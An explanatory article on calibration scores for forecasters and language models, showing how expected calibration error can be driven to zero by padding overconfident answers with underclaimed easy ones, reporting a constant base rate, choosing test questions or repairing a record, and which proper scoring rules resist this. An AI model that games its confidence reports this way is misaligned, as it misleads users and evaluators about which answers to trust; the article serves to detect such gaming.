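# Gaming calibration metrics by mixing confident and hedged answers, and how to test for it

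## What calibration and coverage scores measure

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days that get a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage the forecaster uses. A language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

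Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated even if only one makes useful forecasts. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but only the first helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. The same can happen with two language models that are each right half the time. If one assigns 100% to its correct answers and 0% to its wrong ones, and the other assigns 50% to every answer, both are calibrated, but only the first model's scores show which answers are wrong.

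### Confidence, bins and the expected calibration error

Confidence is a model's stated or implied probability that its answer is correct. It can appear in the answer itself ("80% sure"). Researchers can also compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares all three methods. A hedged answer has middling or low confidence, or gives a wide set of possibilities. The base rate is the overall share of correct answers, regardless of confidence.

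Much of machine learning takes its formal definition from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Evaluators cannot check this at every confidence level on a finite test, because too few answers share exactly the same confidence. They therefore sort the answers into bins of the same or similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's fall below it and an underconfident model's rise above it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each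 bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few answers.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (bin size / N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

where N is the number of answers. Ten answers are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives four answers with confidence 0.9, four with 0.6 and two with 0.2, and gets six right as follows.

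| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.16. On average, weighting by bin size, confidence misses accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Sorting the same ten answers into two wide bins, split at 0.5, lowers the ECE to 0.04 without any change to the model. The upper bin holds eight answers with mean confidence 0.75, of which six are correct, so its accuracy is also 0.75 and its gap is zero. The model was overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and these errors cancel when the answers share a bin.

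An ECE therefore depends on the bins used to calculate it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses ten bins of equal width and notes that the results are sensitive to that choice. It also reports the signed difference between confidence and correctness, which shows whether a model leans towards overconfidence. For the ten answers above, this difference is +0.04, so the model looks only slightly overconfident. Matta and colleagues use twenty bins and take the square root of the average squared gap. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) restricts predictions to a fixed grid of values and treats each value as its own bin. Two published "calibration errors" may therefore be different quantities. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the binned version tends to overestimate the true error.

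### Coverage

A model can hedge without giving a confidence percentage, for example by listing several candidate diagnoses or giving a range of years. Such a set or interval of possible answers is called a prediction set. Marginal coverage is the share of prediction sets, across all cases, that contain the true answer.

Coverage is calibration applied to sets. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) presents the two side by side, using the example of a forecaster who gives a 75% interval for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, say 63 to 67°F. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 75% of such intervals contain the actual maximum.

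Suppose a model dates ten paintings by giving a range of years for each, and its developer promises 80% coverage. If eight of the ten ranges contain the true year, coverage is 80% and the promise holds. The width of the ranges doesn't affect the score. For a painting from 1642, the ranges 1640–1645 and 1400–1900 each count as one hit. The score also doesn't depend on which two paintings the model missed. If they were the only two Japanese paintings in the test, marginal coverage would still be 80%.

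### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

ECE and coverage describe batches of answers, and neither has a meaning for a single one. An older kind of score puts a penalty on each answer and then averages. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau, where the worry was that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather. Brier's words for this were "hedging" and "playing the system", meaning that a forecaster announces something other than what he thinks will occur. (A hedged answer in the sense used here is a different thing, and may be perfectly honest.) Brier's remedy was to average the squared difference between forecast and outcome. For a model's confidence in its answers the usual form today is

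Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

with outcome 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Brier's own formula added up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so the 1950 figures run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. On ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the days, the Weather Bureau scored 0.19 on that scale. A forecaster with no skill who put down 30% every day would have scored 0.42.

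The ten answers in the table have a Brier score of 0.176 and an ECE of 0.16. A second model that gives the same answers with a confidence of 0.6 in each has an ECE of exactly zero, because six of the ten are correct, but a worse Brier score of 0.24. The two scores therefore rank the models in opposite order. For a user who wants to know which answers to check, the Brier ranking is the sensible one, because the original model gave its two lowest confidences to wrong answers. The Brier score also differs between the forecasters in Foster and Hart's alternating weather, where the one who knows the pattern scores 0 and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

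What makes the Brier score hard to play is that it is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability that an answer is correct and r the confidence the model reports. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is correct and r² if it is wrong, so

expected penalty = q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²
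= (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't contain r, so no report can change it. The term (r − q)² is zero when r = q and positive otherwise. With q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, and either hedging to 0.5 or exaggerating to 0.9 raises the penalty to 0.25.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. With q = 0.7, that is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so the rule would reward the model for claiming certainty it doesn't have. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952. The Brier score is one of many proper rules. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, point out that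 every decision under uncertainty generates one, because the loss a person suffers from acting on the forecast as if it were true is a proper score.

Even a forecaster who reports every probability truthfully has a worse expected Brier score on uncertain questions than on easy ones, because the q(1 − q) term remains. A Brier score of 0.2 could therefore come from a poor forecaster or a hard test. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparisons only between forecasts of exactly the same set of cases.

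### What follows from a low ECE

A low ECE means that the model's confidence is right on average. It doesn't follow that the confidence is right for each kind of question or that it is informative, though readers tend to infer both.

A model's mean confidence can never differ from its overall accuracy by more than its ECE, because gaps in opposite directions can only reduce the overall difference. In the ten-answer example, the overall difference was 0.04 and the ECE was 0.16. A model with an ECE of 0.02 is therefore neither grossly overconfident nor grossly underconfident across the test as a whole, which is useful to know because many models would be one or the other.

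Matta and colleagues point out that calibration depends on both the confidence function and the distribution of questions, so a model calibrated on a full test set may be badly miscalibrated on any part of it. They illustrate this with the questions the model got wrong, where accuracy is zero and any positive confidence is an error. That example is a little too easy, because a model could only pass such a test by reporting zero confidence on every question. Dawid's 1982 theorem excludes this kind of selection. For rain forecasts, it covers any subset of days that someone picks using what they know beforehand, but not subsets picked by looking at whether it rained. The worrying cases are groups a user can recognise in advance, such as a topic or a language. If a model attaches 0.7 to every answer and gets 90% of geography questions and 50% of chemistry questions right, its ECE is zero on a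 test with equal numbers of both, but a chemist who relies on the 0.7 will trust its answers too much.

A low ECE doesn't show that a model's confidence is informative. Any model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, even if its answers don't depend on the question. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example in which seven of ten pictures show cats, and a classifier that labels every picture a cat with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated.

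A treatment decision shows the practical loss. Rothblum and Yona discuss a treatment whose benefit to a patient who needs it is 19 times its harm to one who doesn't, so doctors should treat anyone whose risk exceeds 5%. When risk estimates are calibrated, applying the 5% threshold is the best way to decide from those estimates alone. But if the predictor gives every patient the base rate, the estimates are all above 5% or all not, and the doctor treats everyone or no one. Calibration ensures that this is the better of the two blanket policies, but the doctor could have chosen it from the base rate without any predictor.

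*CALIBER* (2026) warns that ECE can mislead on its own for this reason, and also reports the Brier score and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so a model with constant confidence gets 0.5, the same as guessing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) both mention the case of constant confidence while defining their terms. ECE is still the most common calibration measure in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but readers who see it alone in a results table get no warning that it can mislead.

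### Early history

In 1950, Brier compared forecast and observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts in a table that was effectively a reliability diagram. When the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier also cautioned that even a good match between the two frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts are, since that also depends on how often the forecasters give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

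Dawid's 1982 paper gave the standard definition of calibration: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, 30% should occur in the long run. Its main result is that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect to be well calibrated, however poor the record so far. Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of coherence. He also noted briefly that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good, because a forecaster who always quoted the long-term frequency of rain would be calibrated.

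DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call that forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" and use the term refinement for what is missing. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could produce the second's forecasts from the first's by adding only randomness. Perfect forecasts for the alternating weather are more refined than "50% every day" because anyone can produce the constant forecast by ignoring the perfect ones, but adding randomness to the constant forecast can't reveal which days will be wet. The constant forecaster is the least refined in this ordering, and the forecaster who always correctly announces 0% or 100% is the most refined.

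DeGroot and Fienberg also considered a person who picks one of two well-calibrated forecasters at random each day and passes on that person's forecast. The resulting forecasts are still well calibrated, even if one of the two forecasters is useless.

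## How mixed answers produce a low calibration error

A model can have an expected calibration error of zero while its confidence is wrong on every question. In an invented example, four models take a test of 1,000 questions, 250 each of easy trivia, hard trivia, easy medicine and hard medicine. They give identical answers, so they are equally accurate and differ only in the confidence they report.

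The chance of a correct answer is 0.9 on an easy trivia question, 0.5 on a hard trivia question, 0.7 on an easy medicine question and 0.3 on a hard medicine question. These are true chances, meaning that nothing else about a question would help predict whether the answer is right. With 250 questions of each kind, the expected number of correct answers is 225 + 125 + 175 + 75 = 600, so the expected accuracy is 0.6.

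| Questions | True chance | Informed | Constant | Mixing | Topic-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trivia | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hard trivia | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Easy medicine | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hard medicine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The informed model reports the true chance, and the constant model reports the base rate every time. The mixing model separates easy questions from hard ones but ignores the topic, so it reports 0.8 on easy questions (the average of 0.9 and 0.7) and 0.4 on hard ones. The topic-average model ignores difficulty and reports the average for each topic. Sorting each model's answers by confidence gives these bins:

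| Model | Confidence | Answers | Expected correct | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.9 | 250 | 225 | 0.9 |
| Informed | 0.7 | 250 | 175 | 0.7 |
| Informed | 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 0.5 |
| Informed | 0.3 | 250 | 75 | 0.3 |
| Constant | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 |
| Mixing | 0.8 | 500 | 225 + 175 = 400 | 0.8 |
| Mixing | 0.4 | 500 | 125 + 75 = 200 | 0.4 |
| Topic-average | 0.7 | 500 | 225 + 125 = 350 | 0.7 |
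| Topic-average | 0.5 | 500 | 175 + 75 = 250 | 0.5 |

Expected accuracy equals confidence in every row, so all four models have an expected gap of zero in every bin.

Yet the mixing model's confidence is off by 0.1 on all 1,000 questions. It is underconfident on trivia and overconfident on medicine, and the errors cancel because each bin holds equal numbers of both. Someone who asks only about medicine gets only overconfident answers, so the errors don't cancel. Suppose a clinic lets its staff act on any answer with a confidence of at least 0.75 and makes them check the rest. Staff using the mixing model would act on every easy medicine answer, and 30% of those would be wrong, while staff using the informed model would check all of them.

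The topic-average model is wrong by 0.2 on every question, and the constant model is wrong by 0.1 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half. ECE doesn't distinguish any of these models from the informed one, but the Brier score does.

Reporting accuracy next to ECE doesn't solve the problem, since all four models have the same accuracy. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, construct a classifier that only ever outputs 0.2 or 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated and makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions, but its score differs from the true probability for every input. They also give a medical example. If a calibrated cancer-risk model assigns 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of them have cancer, but the group could consist of some patients who all have it and others of whom only 20% do. (The two subgroups would have to be equally large.)

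All of these figures are expected values. On an actual run, chance would push each bin's accuracy slightly away from its confidence, and small bins vary more than large ones. The informed model would have an ECE of about 0.022 on average, the mixing and topic-average models about 0.015, and the constant model about 0.011, so the best of the four models would usually have the highest ECE. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing a model's confidences with their own average never raises its ECE, whatever the outcomes, and that the same holds for the other calibration measures in use before theirs. All four models have an average confidence of 0.6, so the constant model's ECE can't be higher than that of any other model.

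### The constant model in practice

To copy the constant model, a developer needs to know only the overall accuracy. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes in its section on gaming ECE that this takes no labelled validation data if the accuracy is already known, and that people could use the trick to win competitions and benchmarks.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) estimated a widely used image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, then used that estimate as the confidence for every one of another 40,000. They called this "mean replacement recalibration" and compared it with established methods, including temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less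 confident in every answer without changing the answers.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

(These Brier scores add up the squares for all 1,000 picture categories, so like Brier's 1950 figures they run from 0 to 2.)

In a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, mean replacement would have looked like a new state of the art, with a fourteenth of the ECE of temperature scaling and no loss of accuracy. The Brier score reveals the problem, because it is worse than with no recalibration. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers, including two early studies of language models, had reported little beyond accuracy and ECE or close variants of it. They accepted those papers' findings and didn't accuse anyone of using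 the trick, but they objected that readers couldn't have ruled it out.

The warning has since become fairly common. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for classifiers, calls the constant-confidence modification "absurd" but still reports ECE because a very high value indicates bad confidences. That seems right, since a high ECE on a test large enough to rule out chance is evidence against a model, even though a low ECE is only weak evidence for it.

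In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column. Developers therefore currently have little to gain from a misleadingly low ECE, but they would have more to gain if the new column showed only ECE.

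Milder flattening happens without anyone trying to game the score. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) applied temperature scaling to a question-answering system on HotpotQA, a dataset the system hadn't been trained on, where it got about a quarter of the questions right. ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.125, but every confidence now lay between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed in the same bins. The paper proposed another measure, MacroCE, which averages the distance between confidence and outcome separately for correct and wrong answers, then gives the two averages equal weight. Any constant confidence scores 0.5 on it. Temperature scaling moved the system from 0.457 to 0.455, so by this measure its confidence was nearly useless both before and after. MacroCE rewards exaggerated certainty because it uses unsquared distances, but it does show that the large drop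 in ECE brought almost no gain in telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the same pattern in several methods for estimating a language model's confidence. The tuned temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions alike. ECE improved because average confidence moved closer to accuracy, but the separation between correct and incorrect answers didn't improve.

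If a model has no information about which of its answers are right, the best confidence it can report for every answer is the base rate, and varying its confidence would be worse. But ECE is zero both for this model and for one that has the information and reports the base rate anyway.

### How much error a bin can hide

In the mixing model's upper bin, each easy trivia answer is 0.1 too low and makes up for one easy medicine answer that is 0.1 too high. Bigger overclaims need more padding. Suppose a bin with stated confidence c holds n1 overclaimed answers, whose true chance p is below c, and n2 padding answers, whose true chance q is above c. The expected gap is zero when the expected number of correct answers matches the stated confidence:

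n1 × p + n2 × q = c × (n1 + n2)

Rearranging gives n2 × (q − c) = n1 × (c − p), and so

n2 / n1 = (c − p) / (q − c)

If the padding answers are certain to be correct, q is 1 and the ratio becomes

n2 / n1 = (c − p) / (1 − c)

If a model claims 90% confidence in an answer that is no better than a coin flip (p = 0.5), it overclaims by 0.4. It underclaims by 0.1 when it marks a certain answer down to 90%, so four certain answers offset one coin flip (0.4 / 0.1 = 4). On average, 4.5 of these five answers are correct, which is exactly the claimed 90%.

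If the model had given the four certain answers a confidence of 1, the overclaim would have been alone in its bin with a gap of 0.4, and the ECE over the five answers would have been 0.08. Lowering those four confidences makes them inaccurate but reduces the ECE to zero. Padding each overclaim with only two certain answers still reduces the bin's gap to 0.07, because the bin's expected accuracy is 0.83.

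The table gives the number of certain answers needed to hide one overclaim.

| Stated confidence | If the overclaimed answer is right half the time | If it is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 99 |

A 90% confidence bin is well calibrated if nine in ten of its answers are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong, because a tenth of the answers given with 90% confidence should be wrong. But the wrong answers may all be to one recognisable kind of question, such as questions about a particular drug. Anyone who asks about that drug then sees "90%" and gets a wrong answer every time.

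The average error in a calibrated bin with confidence c is largest when every answer is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A share c of the answers is then right, each with a confidence that is 1 − c too low, and a share 1 − c is wrong, each with a confidence that is c too high. The average error is therefore 2c(1 − c), which is 0.18 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5. The forecaster who says 50% every day when it rains on alternate days reaches this maximum. High-confidence bins can hide less error on average than bins near 0.5, but the individual errors they hide can be very large for the people affected.

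### Soares's calibration graph

People are also tempted to pad their answers, even when they are only training themselves. In *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, a post on the blog Minding Our Way, AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes this temptation while using the Calibration Game, a phone app that plots how often its user's answers are right at each level of confidence. In his example, the graph shows overconfidence at 80% after 30 questions. Once there is enough data, the honest response is to say 60% when an answer feels like 80%, but it is easier to straighten the graph by entering 80% for a few answers he is 90% sure of.

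The app also shows an accuracy score, and Soares notes that someone who wanted to maximise it would keep answering as well as possible. But he found it hard to stop himself from fixing the graph when he wasn't paying attention. He felt the same temptation, to a lesser extent, when recording predictions in his private book. If only half of his 80% predictions had come true, he was tempted to record something he thought more than 90% likely as an 80% prediction.

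With c = 0.8, p = 0.5 and padding that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a ratio of 0.3 / 0.1, so Soares would need three predictions with lowered confidence to offset each overconfident one. His account is one person's report about his own mind, and he admits that he probably missed most instances, but it suggests that wanting a tidy graph can be enough to cause padding. Soares could see his past results and correct for them, while a model that answers each question separately would have to learn the habit in training.

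### What padding needs and what limits it

Padding uses up easy questions, and the ratio determines how many. On a test of mainly hard questions, padding can't hide many overclaims at 90%. It can't hide any at 100%, because answers can't be right more than 100% of the time. But many tests have easy questions to spare. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses six domains with questions of the same form ("Name one X that satisfies Y"). Models get almost everything right in the language and river domains and much less in the region and award domains.

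Mixing answers this way also requires some way to tell which questions are easy. A developer who sets confidence by topic can use past results. A model doing it unaided would need some information about its own chances on each question, and there is good evidence that models have it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on a model's internal activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would solve a maths or coding problem. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and settings, where guessing would give 0.5. For one coding model, word frequencies in the problem text alone gave 0.86, against 0.91 for the probe, so a problem's wording is sometimes almost as predictive as the model's activations. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) also estimates difficulty from a model's internal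 state after it has processed only the question.

The signal was weaker for models that reason at length. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information was there but a linear probe couldn't detect it. These experiments show that models carry information they could use for padding, but not that any model's stated confidence uses it that way, because the researchers trained the probes themselves on problems whose results they knew.

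Padding takes more answers when the supposedly certain ones are sometimes wrong. Hiding a coin flip at 90% confidence takes four of them if they are always right, eight if they are right 95% of the time, and twenty if they are right 92% of the time. If they are right only 90% of the time, no number is enough.

Finally, padding works only if the scorer bins the easy and hard questions together. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* scores each domain separately and averages the results, because in a pooled score the easy domains would mask poor calibration in the hard ones. Scoring trivia and medicine separately would also expose the mixing model, but the topic-average model would pass.

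Pooling answers can hide unintentional calibration errors. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and derived its confidence from how consistent its repeated answers were. The reliability curve for the pooled answers lay close to the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

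Even when padding succeeds, it makes the answers less useful. The four certain answers now carry the same 90% confidence as the coin flip, so a user can no longer tell which ones to rely on without checking.

### Choosing the questions

A low ECE can also come from the choice of test questions, with no change to the model's confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a model that has the same confidence q in every answer. If its accuracy on the test is a, then

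ECE = |a − q|

and anyone who can change a can change the score. Suppose a model says 0.9 every time and gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, for an ECE of 0.3. If the tester adds 3,000 questions that the model is certain to get right, it now has 3,600 correct answers out of 4,000, which is 90%, and the ECE is zero. The padding formula gives the same result, (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.9) = 3 easy questions for each original one. The model is as overconfident on the original 1,000 questions as before.

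Si and colleagues resampled a question-answering system's predictions so that 10%, 50% or 90% were correct. Before recalibration, the system's ECE fell as the share of correct answers rose. The system was overconfident, so raising its accuracy brought it closer to its confidence.

This affects comparisons between models even when nobody has chosen questions that favor one of them. If two models give 100% confidence to every answer, right or wrong, the more accurate one has the lower ECE. Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models with and without extended reasoning, on five datasets. Across 40 comparisons, the larger a model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the apparent progress in calibration may therefore just be progress in accuracy.

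As a remedy, they compared each pair of models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, typically about 78% of the test. Many of the calibration advantages shrank, and the ranking often reversed. This method can help show which of two models assigns higher confidence to its mistakes. But it selects questions by their outcomes, which Dawid's theorem doesn't cover, so it can't establish that either model is well calibrated.

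## Why calibration scores reward misreporting, and scores designed not to

The constant model usually has the lowest ECE of the four on an actual test because ECE counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as errors, and these add up to less when a model's answers fall into fewer bins. A forecaster can therefore get a better score by reporting something other than the true probabilities.

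### Noise on a finite test

In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 50 by about 4 on average. Similarly, if a model correctly gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.5, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will average about 0.04. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

Suppose N answers fill k bins equally, and each answer has a true chance of about q of being correct. Each bin holds N/k answers, so its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)k/N), and the average size of a random miss is about 0.8 standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an expected ECE of roughly

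0.8 × √(q(1 − q) × k / N)

For 200 answers with true chances near 0.5, this comes to 0.03 with one bin and 0.11 with fifteen.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, using 200 answers and 15 bins each time and confidences that imitated those of a real image classifier. The measured error was consistently well above the true value of zero. They then imitated ten image classifiers in the same way and compared each one's measured calibration error with its true error. The overestimate grew as the true error shrank, and was worst for perfect calibration. Using too few bins can instead underestimate a miscalibrated model's error, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

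Small tests therefore provide little information about good models. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 answers to reliably detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. The noise also affects the choice between recalibration methods. The standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten classifiers, compared with seven for a measure of their own. Their measure puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises with confidence.

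They also doubt the value of training a model to reduce its calibration error on small batches. They cite work that used batches of 128 examples, and they would want about a thousand. With only 128, much of the measured error is noise, and a model can reduce that noise by using fewer distinct confidence values.

### Why pooling pays

Hartline and colleagues give an extreme case of this incentive. Each question has its own true probability, drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3, and the scorer puts two answers in the same bin only if their confidences are exactly equal. An honest model almost never reports the same number twice, so every bin holds one answer. Each bin's accuracy is therefore 0 or 1, and the confidence is at least 1/3 away from both. The honest model's ECE is at least 1/3 no matter how long the test is, and averages about 0.48.

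A model that always reports 0.5 has only one bin. Its ECE is the distance between its accuracy and 0.5, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T on a test of T questions and averages about 0.004 with 10,000 questions. A model that always reports 0.51 is miscalibrated, but would still score about 0.01. ECE with exact-value bins therefore ranks a miscalibrated model that reports the same number for every question far ahead of a calibrated model that reports the true probability for each one.

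Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. With ten bins of equal width, the honest model's answers fall into four, and on 10,000 questions its ECE averages about 0.008, still twice that of the constant 0.5. The constant's advantage is small next to a real calibration error of 5 or 10 points, and with fixed bins it disappears as the number of questions grows. It matters when ranking good models whose scores differ by a point or less, as the top entries on a leaderboard might.

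Replacing all confidences with their average never raises ECE. All the answers then fall into one bin, so the new ECE is the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, which is never larger than the original ECE.

The same reasoning applies to two measures that theorists designed to avoid the arbitrary edges of bins. Smooth calibration error gives each answer a weight between −1 and 1 that may change only gradually with confidence, then takes the largest possible average of weight × (confidence − outcome). The weights can all be 1 or all be −1, so this error is at least as large as the overall difference. Distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the confidences that would make them calibrated. It is also at least as large as the overall difference, because the average of calibrated confidences must equal the accuracy.

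### Repairing a record

A forecaster who predicts one day at a time sees how earlier forecasts turned out and can use later ones to improve the overall calibration score, but a model that answers a fixed test in one go gets no such feedback.

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) describe an example with three blocks of equal length, say 100 days each. In the first block, each day has an independent 50% chance of rain. The second block is always dry and the third always wet, and the forecaster knows all this. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout the first block, then 0%, then 100%. If it rains on 56 of the first 100 days, the 50% forecasts have a gap of 0.06 and make up a third of all forecasts, so the ECE is 0.02.

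A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the first 100 days, notices the six surplus days of rain, and then says 50% on 12 later days despite being certain they will be dry. It has now rained on 56 of the 112 days with a 50% forecast, so the ECE is exactly zero. If it had rained on only 44 of the first 100 days, the forecaster would have said 50% on 12 days that were certain to be wet. The Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.083 to 0.093.

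These 12 forecasts are padding of the kind Soares was tempted to use on his calibration graph. A model that pads its answers all at once can only balance its expected errors, so chance still leaves a gap. The sequential forecaster can cancel that gap exactly because it has already seen the earlier outcomes.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a coin-flip day, a dry day and a wet day repeat in that order, so the forecaster can repair each error within two days and end every cycle with a perfect record. The paper also shows that the trick doesn't depend on having days whose weather is known in advance. For any sequence of independent events whose probabilities all stay clear of 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's smooth calibration error, summed rather than averaged over T days, grows like √T. A strategic forecaster can keep that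 sum down to some power of the logarithm of T, which grows far more slowly.

### Calibration without any knowledge

A forecaster can even achieve calibration without knowing anything about the weather. By choosing forecasts partly at random, they can make the long-run calibration error as small as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired, on any sequence of wet and dry days, even one that depends on the earlier forecasts. Foster and Vohra first published this theorem in 1998, and *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof of a version of it.

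The randomness is essential because an opponent who controlled the weather could defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points, in the same direction as the others in its bin.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against this opponent. Suppose the opponent had to announce a strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage on a fixed list, and be calibrated to within the rounding error. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player in a finite game of this kind is no worse off going first if the player may randomise. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does equally well without any announcement.

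*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains how such a strategy works. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that its error will tend to offset earlier errors. Suppose it has rained on three more of the "60%" days than the forecasts implied, and on one fewer of the "70%" days. The forecaster then says 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4, choosing the forecast with the worse record less often. Rain would worsen the 60% record and improve the 70% record, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains, and the small remainder depends on the gap between the two forecasts.

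Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", since it predicts nothing about tomorrow. They suggest that it may partly explain why well-known election forecasters and the "superforecasters" in geopolitical tournaments are so well calibrated. They don't claim that these forecasters hedge on purpose, but they think it would be interesting to check whether the forecasters' errors offset earlier ones.

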